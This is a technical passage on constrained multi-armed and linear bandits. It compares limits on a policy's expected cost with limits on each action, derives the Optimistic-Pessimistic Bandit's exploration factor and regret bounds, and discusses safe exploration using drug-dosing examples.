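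Limiting only the expected cost is reasonable for some costs. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a company that sends notifications through its app and counts each customer who opts out as a cost. They use it to introduce the stricter constraint on actions, but it better suits a constraint on the average. Suppose the company has 100,000 customers. If it uses a schedule that makes 1% of them opt out, it expects to lose 1,000 customers. It expects to lose the same number if it uses a schedule that makes 10% opt out for only a tenth of its customers and sends the rest nothing. The losses all fall on the company and add up, and none of them is a disaster for the person who opts out.

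However, if the company cares only about how many customers it loses, a limit on the total would work just as well. It needs another reason to limit the expected cost in every round, such as avoiding a sudden wave of opt-outs.

Medical harm often doesn't add up in this way, since one severe reaction may be much worse than ten mild ones. A trial's designers could allow for that by giving severe reactions a higher cost, which would make the linear program use the most harmful treatments less often. But a doctor may still have to give a patient a treatment already known to be unsafe.

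The objection goes too far in one respect, because mixing raises the average reward, and choosing each patient's dose at random spreads the risk evenly over patients. The objection holds only if a better average doesn't justify knowingly giving someone a harmful dose, which is a question of medical ethics that the mathematics can't settle.

The two groups disagree less than their exchange suggests. In their work on linear bandits, Chen and colleagues accept that a low cost in one round can offset a high cost in another when the cost is the use of a resource. Pacchiano and colleagues, who argue for averaging, named medical diagnosis in their 2021 conference paper as a field where strict constraints would be too conservative. They name no field in the corresponding passage of the journal paper, and they acknowledge in its conclusion that for some problems a limit on expected cost isn't enough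 to ensure safety. In their work on drug dosing, Dragazis and Pacchiano measured regret against the best single dose that meets their constraint for each patient, so a learner loses nothing against that benchmark by refusing to give doses that break the constraint.

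## When do the policy constraint and the action constraint come to the same thing?

In the two-arm example, no arm lies between arm 1 and arm 2, so a learner can use the permitted cost only by playing arm 2 occasionally. A drug dose can be divided, so a doctor could give every patient a tenth of a dose instead of giving one patient in ten a full dose.

Let d be the dose, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and suppose for now that the mean reward and the mean cost both equal d. With τ = 0.1, a policy that gives a full dose one time in ten and nothing otherwise has an expected reward and an expected cost of 0.1. A constant dose of 0.1 has the same mean reward and cost. It also satisfies the action constraint, because no patient receives a dose with a mean cost above 0.1.

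### Replacing a mixed policy with its average action

This replacement works for any linear bandit with a convex action set, which means that every weighted average of available actions is itself an available action. If the policy π draws action x with probability π(x), its average action is

x̄ = Σₓ π(x) x

Pacchiano and colleagues call this the "expected action" of the policy. Because the mean cost is linear, the cost of the average action equals the average of the costs:

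⟨x̄, μ⟩ = Σₓ π(x) ⟨x, μ⟩ ≤ τ

The same equation with θ in place of μ shows that the expected reward doesn't change either.

In the drug example from the first section, each unit of the first drug does 0.02 of harm and each unit of the second does 0.05. A cocktail with four units of the first drug and two of the second has a mean cost of 0.18, and one unit of the first drug alone has a mean cost of 0.02. A policy that chooses between them with a fair coin flip has an expected cost of 0.1, but half the patients get a cocktail with nearly twice the permitted cost. The average of the two cocktails has 2.5 units of the first drug and one of the second. Its mean cost is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which is within the limit, so every patient can have it.

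The two constraints therefore have the same optimal value. A safe action is also a feasible policy (one that plays it with probability 1), so the best policy's expected reward is at least that of the best safe action. It can't be higher, because the policy's average action is safe and has the same expected reward. The same argument holds with several costs. In the earlier example, an even mixture of two actions with costs (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) breaks one of the limits on every draw. If the action halfway between them exists, its cost is (0.1, 0.1), which is within both limits.

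Two papers first set out the action constraint. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* assumes a convex action set, and according to Pacchiano and colleagues, the other paper does too. In the problems those papers study, a learner that knows all the means can earn no more reward under a policy constraint than under the action constraint. The extra reward that Pacchiano and colleagues hope for has to come from non-convex action sets, such as a finite list of arms, or from nonlinear rewards and costs.

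Even when the two constraints give the same optimal value, some feasible policies can be unsafe. When cost equals dose, any mixture with an average dose of 0.1 is optimal, including the one that sometimes gives a full dose. A learner can therefore have zero regret and still play unsafe actions, unless it makes the replacement.

In *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits*, Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2023) first find the best average action among all weighted averages of the available actions. They then find a distribution with that average and draw an action from it. If the action set is convex, the learner can skip the draw and play the average.

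In one simulation by Afsharrad and colleagues, the action set is not convex because it consists of five separate discs in a plane. The policy's average can fall in a gap between discs, where there is no action to play, so the learner draws one of five points instead. They report that the average stayed in the safe region for all 300 rounds. This confirms that the policy constraint held, but it doesn't show whether the points drawn were safe.

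In another simulation, the actions form a single disc, and the best average action lies on its edge. A point on the edge of a disc can't be the average of other points in the disc, so the only optimal policy plays that one safe action every time.

### Curved costs and rewards

Reward and cost needn't be linear. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph, and concave if the line never rises above it. For a convex cost c and a concave reward r, Jensen's inequality gives

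c(x̄) ≤ Σₓ π(x) c(x) ≤ τ

r(x̄) ≥ Σₓ π(x) r(x)

For two actions this is the definition, and for more actions it follows by combining them two at a time. The average action is then at least as safe and at least as good as the mixed policy. The action set must still be convex so that it contains the average action.

Suppose the cost of a dose is d² and the reward is still d. Giving a full dose one time in ten has an expected cost of 0.1, as before, but a constant dose of 0.1 now costs only 0.01. Everyone's dose can therefore rise to √0.1, or about 0.316, before its cost reaches 0.1, and that dose gives more than three times the mixture's expected reward.

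The expected cost falls because the doses no longer vary. The average of d² is the square of the average dose plus the variance, here 0.01 + 0.09, so the variance accounts for nine tenths of the mixture's expected cost. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use the matrix form of this identity in *Reinforcement learning for constrained stochastic linear–quadratic control in continuous time*. Their controls must not be negative, as when an investor may not sell short, but they apply the limit to the policy's average "rather than to each sampled action". The learner may therefore try forbidden controls while exploring, and it takes the average as its final answer. They find that with quadratic costs, exploration can change which average is best, and they give a condition under which it does not.

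*Update or Wait* (2016) applies Jensen's inequality to how long a device should wait before sending fresh data. The penalty for stale data is convex in the waiting time, so a fixed wait does at least as well as a random wait with the same average. The proof averages the wait separately for each possible delay of the previous update, just as a contextual bandit needs a separate average dose for each kind of patient.

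### Where the replacement fails

Many actions can't be averaged. There is no operation halfway between two kinds of surgery, and when actions are only labels on a list, the average isn't even defined. (Star-convex sets, which contain every line from the safe action to another action, allow some averages but not all.)

Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example with two routes and a 1% limit on the chance of failure. Route A has an expected cost of 20 and a 0.5% chance of failure. Route B has an expected cost of 10 but a 1.5% chance of failure, so it breaks the limit. (Here the driver minimizes the cost, and the chance of failure corresponds to our constrained cost.) Choosing between the routes with a fair coin gives an expected cost of 15 and a chance of failure of exactly 1%. A driver who had to pick a single route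 within the limit would take Route A, at an expected cost of 20.

The saving of 5 is known in optimization theory as the duality gap. To compute it, we weight each percentage point of risk by λ, as we did with cost in the two-arm example. Route A is half a point below the limit and scores 20 − 0.5λ, while route B is half a point above it and scores 10 + 0.5λ. The lower of the two scores is highest at λ = 10, where both equal 15, so the gap is 20 − 15 = 5. Ono and colleagues prove that the largest possible gain from mixing equals this gap, provided some mixture stays strictly below the limits. In the two-arm example, the gap is the 0.05 per round that averaging gains.

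Even when every intermediate dose is available, mixing doses can earn more reward if the cost is concave in the dose. Suppose the mean cost is √d. A constant dose is safe only if √d ≤ 0.1, so it earns at most 0.01. Giving a full dose one time in ten and no dose otherwise also has an expected cost of 0.1, but it earns 0.1, ten times as much. This exposes one patient in ten to the full cost of 1. No feasible policy does better, because d ≤ √d for doses between 0 and 1, so the average dose can't exceed the expected cost. Giving every patient the average dose of 0.1 would violate the constraint, since its mean cost is about 0.316, more than three times the threshold.

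A convex reward causes a different problem. If the cost is d and the reward is d², the average dose of 0.1 is safe, but its reward is only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the mixture.

| Mean reward | Mean cost | Highest safe constant dose | Its reward | Best mixed policy | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | d | 0.1 | 0.1 | any with an average dose of 0.1 | 0.1 |
| d | d² | 0.316 | 0.316 | constant dose of 0.316 | 0.316 |
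| d | √d | 0.01 | 0.01 | full dose one time in ten | 0.1 |
| d² | d | 0.1 | 0.01 | full dose one time in ten | 0.1 |
| √d | √d | 0.01 | 0.1 | any with an average √d of 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row shows that a concave cost doesn't always make mixing worthwhile. The average dose is still unsafe there, but a constant dose of 0.01 matches the mixture in both cost and reward. For a single drug whose cost rises steadily with the dose, whether mixing helps depends on how reward grows with cost. If each further unit of cost brings the same reward or less, the dose whose mean cost equals the mixture's expected cost gives at least as much reward as the mixture. With a reward of d and a cost of √d, the reward is the square of the cost, so each further unit of cost brings more reward than the one before. Concentrating the permitted cost on a few patients then gives a higher expected reward than a constant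 dose.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model, one response curve scales both reward and cost, so reward is proportional to cost for any one patient. A limit on mean cost would then give the same optimal value for mixed policies as for single doses, whatever the curve's shape, as long as it has no jumps. Dragazis and Pacchiano remark that separate curves for reward and cost would add no theoretical difficulty. That is right for their own constraint, which applies to each dose, but under a limit on mean cost, separate curves could let a mixed policy achieve more reward than any single dose within the limit. For example, a drug's side effects might level off early while its benefit keeps growing, which resembles the case with a cost of √d. Their model allows curves with such nearly flat stretches.

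### How unsafe can the average action be?

If the cost is only slightly concave, the average action can exceed the mixture's expected cost only slightly. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove a bound of this kind for a hybrid truck whose battery must end each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. They train a policy that draws random actions, then drive the truck with the average action. The distance by which the final charge misses the permitted band satisfies

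miss with average actions ≤ average miss with random actions + ½ × C × V

where C limits the curvature of the function from actions to final charge, and V is the variance of the actions, added up over the trip. If the function is a straight line, C is zero and the average action is at least as safe. Otherwise, as Rownak and colleagues point out, a random policy can pass the test while the average action fails it. In an earlier version of their method, the penalty for missing the band faded away because the random trips kept ending inside it, while the average actions took the truck out of it.

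The same reasoning works for a single dose. Suppose the mean cost of a dose d is 1.5d − 0.5d², which is 0 at no dose and 1 at a full dose and has a curvature of 1. A policy that gives a full dose one time in ten and no dose otherwise has an expected cost of 0.1 and a dose variance of 0.09. The average dose therefore costs at most 0.1 + 0.09/2 = 0.145, and here it costs exactly that. This bound doesn't hold for a cost of √d, because the curvature grows without limit as the dose approaches zero.

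### The same average, different observations

So far we have assumed that the learner knows every mean. If it has to estimate them, a constant dose gives it different data than occasional full doses do, even if the two have the same expected reward and cost.

Suppose the learner knows that the mean cost is proportional to the dose, and wants to estimate the mean cost of a full dose. If the noise has standard deviation σ at every dose, the standard error of the estimate is σ divided by the square root of the sum of the squared doses. Over 1,000 rounds, giving a full dose one time in ten and no dose otherwise makes that sum about 100, so the standard error is about 0.1σ. A constant dose of 0.1 makes the sum 10 and the standard error about 0.32σ, so the mixture gives a more precise estimate.

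The comparison reverses if the noise shrinks with the dose, as it does in the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano. Dividing the observed cost by the dose then gives an equally good measurement at every dose above zero, while a round with no dose gives no information. The constant dose yields 1,000 measurements, for a standard error of 0.03σ, and the mixture yields only about 100, for a standard error of 0.1σ.

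The mixture has a worse drawback if the learner doesn't know the shape of the cost curve. The curves d and √d are equal at doses of 0 and 1, so a learner that gives only those two doses can never tell which curve is correct. It therefore can't know whether a constant dose of 0.1 would cost 0.1 or 0.316. It could find out by trying that dose, but if the cost is √d, each trial would break the action constraint.

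Drawing an action also adds a term to the regret bound that Pacchiano and colleagues give for their linear algorithm under the policy constraint. The term covers the difference between the drawn action and the average action, so playing the average would remove it. This doesn't prove that drawing actions slows learning, because the bound doesn't account for the extra information that widely spread actions provide.

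In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) add noise to the actions during training and switch it off at the end, because users often need a predictable policy for safety and traceability. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise and the problem, this leads to the best deterministic policy. They warn that an earlier method, which never randomizes its actions and relies on chance in the environment for variety, may not explore all the options. Their own constraint limits expected total cost, so it doesn't rule out unsafe actions while the noise is on, such as an unsafe random dose given to a patient in a drug trial.

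## How can an algorithm learn while keeping the policy's expected cost below the limit?

The policy constraint applies from round 1, when the learner may know nothing about any action except the safe one. The learner can still explore because the safe action's expected cost is below τ, so the policy can give other actions some probability without exceeding the limit.

### Exploring within the safety gap

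Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has no data on some arm. In the worst case, the arm's mean cost is 1. If the learner plays it with probability p and the safe action otherwise, the policy's expected cost is at most

p × 1 + (1 − p) × c₀

and this stays within τ as long as

p ≤ (τ − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

With τ = 0.1 and c₀ = 0, the learner can play the untested arm up to 10% of the time from the first round. This maximum falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, with c₀ = 0.05, and to about 1.1% with c₀ = 0.09. Several untested arms have to share this probability. If there are ten of them and c₀ = 0, an equal split gives each 1%, so the learner plays each one once in 100 rounds on average.

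The limit on how often the learner can play an arm rises as it gathers data. Once it has established that an arm's mean cost is at most 0.4, it can play that arm 0.1/0.4 = 25% of the time (again with c₀ = 0).

### The Optimistic-Pessimistic Bandit

Pacchiano and colleagues build this kind of exploration into an algorithm for a finite set of arms, the Optimistic-Pessimistic Bandit (OPB). It uses high estimates of both reward and cost, which are optimistic for reward and pessimistic for cost. The user supplies the number of arms K, the number of rounds T, the threshold τ, a failure probability δ, and the safe arm's mean reward r₀ and mean cost c₀. Each round has five steps.

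1. For each arm, the learner averages the rewards and the costs it has observed in the n plays of that arm so far.
2. It computes a confidence width, w = √(2 ln(1/δ′)/n), where δ′ = δ/(4KT). The arm's cost bound is its average cost plus w, and its reward bound is its average reward plus α × w, where α is a number above 1. (The safe arm's cost bound is c₀, which the learner knows.)
3. It solves the linear program that defines the benchmark, with these bounds in place of the true means. The solution is a mixed policy that needs at most two arms, so the learner can find it by checking every arm and every pair.
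4. It draws one arm from this policy and plays it.
5. It adds the observed reward and cost to that arm's data.

The cost bounds keep the policy's expected cost within the limit. An average can differ from the true mean, and K arms over T rounds give many chances for a large error. Dividing δ by 4KT ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, no average is ever off by more than its width. Every cost bound is then at least as high as the true mean cost. The linear program keeps the weighted sum of the bounds at or below τ, so the policy's true expected cost is also at or below τ.

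In an example with two arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the width is about 5.35/√n. The safe arm costs 0 and τ is 0.1. The other arm has a mean cost of 0.05, so it is safe too, but the learner starts without this information. The table is based on the assumption that this arm's observed average cost equals its mean, and it uses the worst-case cost of 1 before the arm's first play.

| Plays of the other arm | Its cost bound | Highest probability the learner can give it |
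|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 2,500 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 11,430 | 0.10 | 100% |

In the last row, the number of plays needed exceeds the number of rounds, so the learner has to keep mixing in the safe arm until the end, even though the other arm is also safe. Part of this caution is avoidable, because the width formula allows for noisier observations than these. Half the width is enough for costs between 0 and 1, which cuts the number of plays needed to about 2,860.

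### Arms the learner has never played

The width formula divides by n, so OPB needs a separate rule for an arm that hasn't been played. Pacchiano and colleagues set that arm's width to zero and give no worst-case cost for it. Taken literally, this rule undermines the guarantee.

They also don't define the average of zero observations. If it is 0 for both reward and cost, a safe arm with a positive reward looks better than any untested arm, and the learner never tries anything else. If an untested arm is instead given a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, the linear program plays it with probability 1. In the two-arm example from the first section, the learner would then be certain to play arm 2 in round 1, at an expected cost of ten times the threshold.

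The guarantee therefore needs a worst-case cost for untested arms. It is enough to start each arm with averages of 0 and a width of 1, which makes the cost bound 1 and the reward bound α. No mean cost exceeds 1, and no mean reward exceeds α. With a single untested arm, the linear program gives it probability (τ − c₀)/(1 − c₀) in round 1, as computed above. The proofs of the constraint and of the regret bound work with these starting values, so only the initialization is wrong.

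Many bandit algorithms avoid the problem by playing every arm once before they start. The policy constraint doesn't allow that here.

### How pessimism can exclude the best policy

Without constraints, optimism is a reliable way to learn. The learner picks the option with the highest upper bound on its reward, and that bound is at least as high as the best option's true reward. If the chosen option is not good, its bound was much too high, and playing it lowers the bound.

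This argument can fail when there is a cost limit. The best mixed policy often has an expected cost of exactly τ, so even a small overestimate of its cost excludes it from the set of policies that the learner considers safe. The highest reward bound in that set may then be lower than the best policy's true reward.

Suppose the safe arm A has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0, and τ is 0.1. The learner also has some data on two other arms.

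| | Mean reward | Mean cost | Average reward so far | Average cost so far | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Arm C | 0.86 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The best policy plays B 20% of the time and A otherwise, and its expected reward is 0.6. The best mixture of C and A earns 0.59. The learner has had bad luck with B, though both averages are still within the confidence width of their true values.

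If α = 1, so that reward and cost have the same width, B has a reward bound of 1 and a cost bound of 0.8. The learner can play B at most 12.5% of the time, and that mixture appears to earn 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.5625. The mixture of C and A appears to earn about 0.59, so the learner chooses that instead. It then gets no new data on B, so the mistaken bounds never change and it keeps losing about 0.01 per round.

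With α = 11, B's reward bound is 0.85 + 11 × 0.15 = 2.5. The mixture with the same 12.5% share of B now appears to earn 0.75, compared with about 0.61 for the mixture of C and A. The learner therefore plays B, and the new data correct the estimates. A bound of 2.5 is unrealistic as an estimate because no mean reward exceeds 1, but it keeps the learner exploring an arm whose cost it has overestimated.

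### Restoring optimism with the safe action

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that a suitable α always prevents this failure. In the proof, they mix the best policy with the safe action until the mixture passes the pessimistic cost test, then show that the mixture's optimistic reward is high enough. The learner never has to compute this mixture.

Let w be the average confidence width of the arms the best policy might draw, counting the safe arm's width as zero. The best policy's true cost is at most τ. Its average observed cost can exceed its true cost by at most w, and the cost bound adds another w, so its pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2w.

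Now follow the best policy with probability γ and play the safe action otherwise. The mixture's pessimistic cost is at most γ(τ + 2w) + (1 − γ)c₀, which equals τ when

γ = (τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + 2w)

In the example, w is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so γ = 0.1/0.16 = 0.625. The mixture plays B with probability 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125, which matches the 12.5% found above.

The mixture gives up some true reward, because it follows the best policy only part of the time. This loss is (1 − γ)(v − r₀). On the other hand, its reward bound is inflated. Even if the average rewards are too low by the full width, the bound still exceeds the true reward by at least γ(α − 1)w. The mixture therefore looks at least as good as the best policy really is if

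γ(α − 1)w ≥ (1 − γ)(v − r₀)

From the formula for γ, the ratio (1 − γ)/γ is 2w/(τ − c₀). Substituting this makes w cancel, and since v is at most 1, the condition holds whenever

α = 1 + 2(1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)

Because w has cancelled, the same α works however much data the learner has. OPB chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass the cost test, so the chosen policy's optimistic reward is also at least v.

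With r₀ = 0.5, c₀ = 0 and τ = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 11. Raising the safe action's cost c₀ to 0.05 would increase the factor to 21. Raising its reward r₀ to 0.9 instead would lower the factor to 3, because a learner that already earns 0.9 has little to gain from the other arms. The idea of unequal widths dates from the 2020 preprint by Pacchiano and colleagues, which used the factor 1 + 2/(τ − c₀). That factor ignores the safe action's reward and would be 21 in the first example.

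The ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) is also an upper limit on λ, the rate at which the best reward increases with the permitted cost at the threshold. This is because raising the permitted cost from c₀ to τ can increase the best reward by at most 1 − r₀, and each further unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the one before. For nonlinear rewards and costs, Pacchiano and colleagues use the ratio as this limit when they multiply it by the uncertainty about each policy's cost and add the result to that policy's optimistic reward.

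### The regret bound

Since the chosen policy's optimistic reward is at least v, its regret in a round is at most the amount by which that optimistic reward exceeds its true reward. This excess is at most α + 1 times the average width of the arms the policy might draw. An arm's width shrinks as 1/√n, so N plays of it contribute an amount proportional to √N. The total over all arms is highest when the learner plays them equally often, which makes it proportional to √(KT). Up to logarithmic factors, OPB's regret is therefore at most of order

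(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × √(KT)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If there are several cost limits, the smallest safety gap takes the place of τ − c₀.

(One sentence in the journal paper has the effect of the ratio backwards, describing learning as harder when the ratio is small. According to the paper's own bounds, it is harder when the ratio is large.)

The full bound, with its constants, is

α × (2√(2KT ln(4KT/δ)) + 4√(T ln(2/δ) ln(4KT/δ)))

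where the second term allows for luck in the draw of the arms. The proof actually gives α + 1 in place of α, so 12 instead of 11 in the example, which makes no difference to the order.

The bound grows more slowly than T, but its constants are large. A learner that always plays arm 1 in the two-arm example has a regret of 0.05 per round. With δ = 0.05, OPB's bound per round doesn't fall below that until about 160 million rounds, so it describes long-run growth but poorly predicts the regret in an actual trial.

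OPB can also run when the safe arm's mean reward and cost are unknown, as long as the user is sure that the arm is safe. The learner first plays only the safe arm until it has estimated both the safety gap, τ − c₀, and 1 − r₀ to within half their true values. If the safety gap is 0.1, r₀ is 0.5, δ is 0.05 and T is a million, the analysis by Pacchiano and colleagues implies that this takes between 14,000 and 56,000 rounds. With T = 10,000, the learner would run out of rounds before it finished estimating the gap.

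### How much regret is unavoidable?

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm that satisfies the policy constraint, and for any sufficiently large T, there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of

√((K − 1)T)/27 and (1 − r₀) / (21(τ − c₀)²)

The first expression is a standard lower bound for bandits without constraints. The second comes from the constraint, and only the safety gap in it is squared.

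The derivation of the second expression uses two problems that differ in the cost of one arm. With τ = 0.1, c₀ = 0 and r₀ = 0.5, the safe arm A earns 0.5, arm B earns 1 at a cost of 0.3, and arm C earns about 0.71. A fourth arm, with a low reward, matters only for the details. In one problem C also costs 0.3, and the best policy plays A two thirds of the time and B one third, for a reward of 0.67. In the other problem C costs 0, and the best policy replaces A with C and earns 0.81. The paper describes C alone as the best policy in that case, overlooking the mixture with B, but the lower bound still holds after the correction.

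To do well on both problems, a learner must find out C's mean cost, which it can do only by playing C. In the problem where C costs 0.3, each play of C loses about 0.29 in reward compared with the best use of the permitted cost. The two possible mean costs differ by three times the safety gap. The number of plays needed to tell them apart is proportional to one over the square of their difference, so a safety gap one tenth as wide requires 100 times as many plays of C.

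With r₀ = 0.5, the second expression is 2.4 for a gap of 0.1, 238 for a gap of 0.01 and 23,800 for a gap of 0.001. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the lower bound grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can learn in the usual sense of achieving sublinear regret.

When T is around 1/(τ − c₀)², √T is about 1/(τ − c₀), so the upper and lower bounds have the same order in the safety gap. They differ in longer runs because OPB's bound still multiplies √T by (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), while the part of the lower bound that grows with T doesn't contain the safety gap. A better algorithm, or a better analysis of OPB, might therefore remove the penalty for a small gap in long runs. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the squared gap in the lower bound is the best possible.

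### The linear version

For linear bandits, Pacchiano and colleagues use the same approach in the Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit (OPLB) algorithm. The learner estimates the reward vector θ and the cost vector μ by least squares. It doesn't have to estimate cost in the direction of the safe action, because it already knows that action's cost, c₀.

The optimistic reward of a policy depends only on its average action x̄:

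⟨x̄, θ̂⟩ + αβ√(x̄ᵀΣ⁻¹x̄)

Here θ̂ is the estimate of θ, β sets the confidence level, and the matrix Σ records how much the learner has tried each direction. The square root is large when x̄ points in a direction the learner has rarely tried. The pessimistic cost has the same form without α. In each round, the learner finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ, and draws an action from it.

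OPLB avoids OPB's difficulty with untested actions because the user supplies a limit on the length of μ, which gives every action a worst-case cost from the start. Its regret bound is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T, with the same α. K unrelated arms form a linear bandit with d = K, but OPB's bound for them is lower than OPLB's by a factor of √K.

OPB's linear program is easy to solve, but the problem OPLB has to solve in each round may be intractable. The square root in the optimistic reward is a convex function of x̄, and a convex function can have many separate peaks along the edge of the set of permitted averages, so a method that climbs towards higher values may stop at the wrong one. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that the problem is already NP-hard for some action sets without any cost limit, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. The optimistic reward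 is a larger obstacle than the cost limit, which describes a convex set of averages that solvers can handle well. Pacchiano and colleagues, however, attribute the difficulty to the set of safe policies.

Afsharrad and colleagues therefore change only how OPLB computes the optimistic reward. OPLB considers every reward parameter θ inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. They replace the ellipsoid with a larger, diamond-shaped region that has 2d corners. The highest optimistic reward always occurs at a corner, so the learner can solve one convex problem per corner and keep the best answer. The cost test and the guarantee that the policy constraint holds stay the same. The larger region raises the regret bound by a factor of about √d.

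They also propose a shortcut that sometimes solves the original problem exactly. The cost limit caps the size of the square root, so the learner can replace the square root in the reward with that cap and maximize the resulting linear function. If the solution uses up the whole cost limit, it also solves the original problem. Otherwise, the learner solves the 2d convex problems. In 1,000 simulated runs of 2,000 rounds each, with actions from a disc, the shortcut had slightly lower regret on average and much lower regret in some runs.

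### What the simulations measured

Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB in two sets of simulations. In one, they generated random problems with 5, 10 or 20 arms. The safe arm had a reward and a cost of 0, and they drew the other arms' means uniformly between 0 and 1. For each number of arms, they tried thresholds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, with ten random problems per setting. Average regret was higher at lower thresholds, where the safety gap was also smaller.

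The other set of experiments used a single problem with four arms, with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Each of four thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 was tested in ten runs. Regret again rose as the threshold fell, the cost stayed within the limit, and the reward approached that of the best policy.

The plots show regret, cost and reward, but unsafe draws were not counted. An average cost below 0.2 can include many draws of the arms that cost 0.4 and 0.5. In the four-arm problem, the highest-reward arm costs 0.2 and is safe at every threshold tested, so the best policy never uses an unsafe arm. Any unsafe draws would come from exploration and should become rarer as the learner improves. The problem therefore does not test the case where the policy constraint is most open to objection, in which the best policy itself uses an unsafe arm.

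In the two-arm example, the learner can play the unsafe arm, arm 2, more often as it learns that arm's cost more accurately. Arm 2 always costs 1, and OPB adds the confidence width to that to get an upper bound on the cost. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.53 after 100 plays of arm 2, so the learner can play it at most 6.5% of the time. After 2,500 plays the maximum is 9%, and it rises towards 10% as the width shrinks.

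## What does an algorithm need to keep every action safe while it learns?

OPB, the bandit algorithm from the previous section, can give an untested arm a 10% probability in round 1, because averaging with the safe arm keeps the policy's expected cost within the limit. The action constraint doesn't allow this, because the learner breaks it if the draw selects the untested arm and that arm's mean cost is above τ.

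### Why unrelated arms make it impossible

Pacchiano and colleagues point out that no algorithm can keep every action safe while it learns if the arms are unrelated. Playing the safe arm gives no information about any other arm's cost, so the learner can find out whether another arm is safe only by playing it.

We can see how much reward this loses by comparing two versions of the two-arm example. In both, arm 1 is the known safe arm and earns 0.5 less per round than arm 2. Arm 2 has a cost of 0 in the first version and 1, as before, in the second.

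Until the learner plays arm 2, all its data come from arm 1, which behaves identically in both problems. The probability that it ever plays arm 2 is therefore the same in both. If the algorithm satisfies the action constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, this probability can be at most δ in the second problem, where arm 2 is unsafe. So it is also at most δ in the first problem, where arm 2 is safe and the learner loses 0.5 in every round without it. The expected regret there is at least

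(1 − δ) × 0.5 × T

With δ = 0.05, that is 4,750 over 10,000 rounds. It grows in proportion to T, so a longer run doesn't help.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, give a more general condition under which a learner can never leave a set of safe actions. Suppose the learner knows the exact cost of every action in the set but cannot use those costs to confirm that any action outside it is safe. The learner must then stay in the set. If the best action in the set has a reward c* lower per round than the best safe action overall, regret is at least c*T.

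A learner with a finite list of arms can avoid this trap if it knows how their costs are related. Suppose it knows that arm 1 costs 0 if arm 2 is safe and 0.05 if arm 2 is unsafe. It can then safely play arm 1 until it knows whether arm 2 is safe. Sridharan and Yoo prove a regret bound under an assumption of this kind, which requires any two possible cost functions to differ by at least a fixed amount on some action already known to be safe.

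### Small steps away from the safe action

In a linear bandit, a single cost vector μ determines the cost of every action, so the cost of one action can show something about the cost of others. But a linear cost isn't enough by itself. Sridharan and Yoo give an example where the cost limit is zero and the learner knows only that the zero action is safe. The zero action costs zero whatever μ is, so playing it reveals nothing about μ, and the learner can't be sure that any other action is safe.

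The learner needs a safety gap and actions close enough to the safe one to fit inside it. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore assume that the action set is star-convex around the safe action x₀. This means that for every available action x, all the points on the straight line from x₀ to x are available too:

(1 − γ)x₀ + γx for every γ between 0 and 1

Every convex set that contains x₀ is star-convex around it, but a star-convex set needn't be convex. Suppose a doctor can give any dose of drug A or any dose of drug B, but never both together. Any allowed dose can be reduced to zero without leaving the set, so the set is star-convex around the zero dose. It isn't convex, because combining half a dose of A with half a dose of B isn't allowed.

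If no action costs more than 1, a step of size γ towards an untested action has a mean cost of at most (1 − γ)c₀ + γ. This stays within τ as long as

γ ≤ (τ − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

The right-hand side equals the limit on the probability of an untested arm under the policy constraint. With τ = 0.1 and c₀ = 0, the learner can start by giving every patient a tenth of a dose.

The cost of a small step reveals the cost of a large one. A step of size γ towards x has an observed cost of

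(1 − γ)c₀ + γ × (mean cost of x) + noise

The learner knows c₀, so it can subtract the first term and divide the rest by γ to estimate the cost of x. But dividing by γ also magnifies the noise. At a tenth of a dose the noise is ten times as large relative to what the learner wants to measure, so it needs 100 times as many trials as it would with full doses. (This assumes that the noise doesn't shrink with the dose.)

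As the estimate improves, the learner can take larger steps. Suppose a full dose has a mean cost of 0.2, so the largest safe dose is half a dose. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner recalculates its dose every 100 rounds, adding two standard errors to its estimate for caution. If its estimates equal the true mean, the dose rises as follows.

| Rounds completed | Upper bound on the cost of a full dose | Dose for the next 100 rounds |
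|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The dose rises quickly at first, because larger doses also give more precise estimates, and then creeps towards 0.5 without passing it.

The costs of drugs A and B can be unrelated in this scheme, because the learner explores each drug separately, starting from no treatment. The same holds for any arms that the learner can try in small amounts.

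### LC-LUCB

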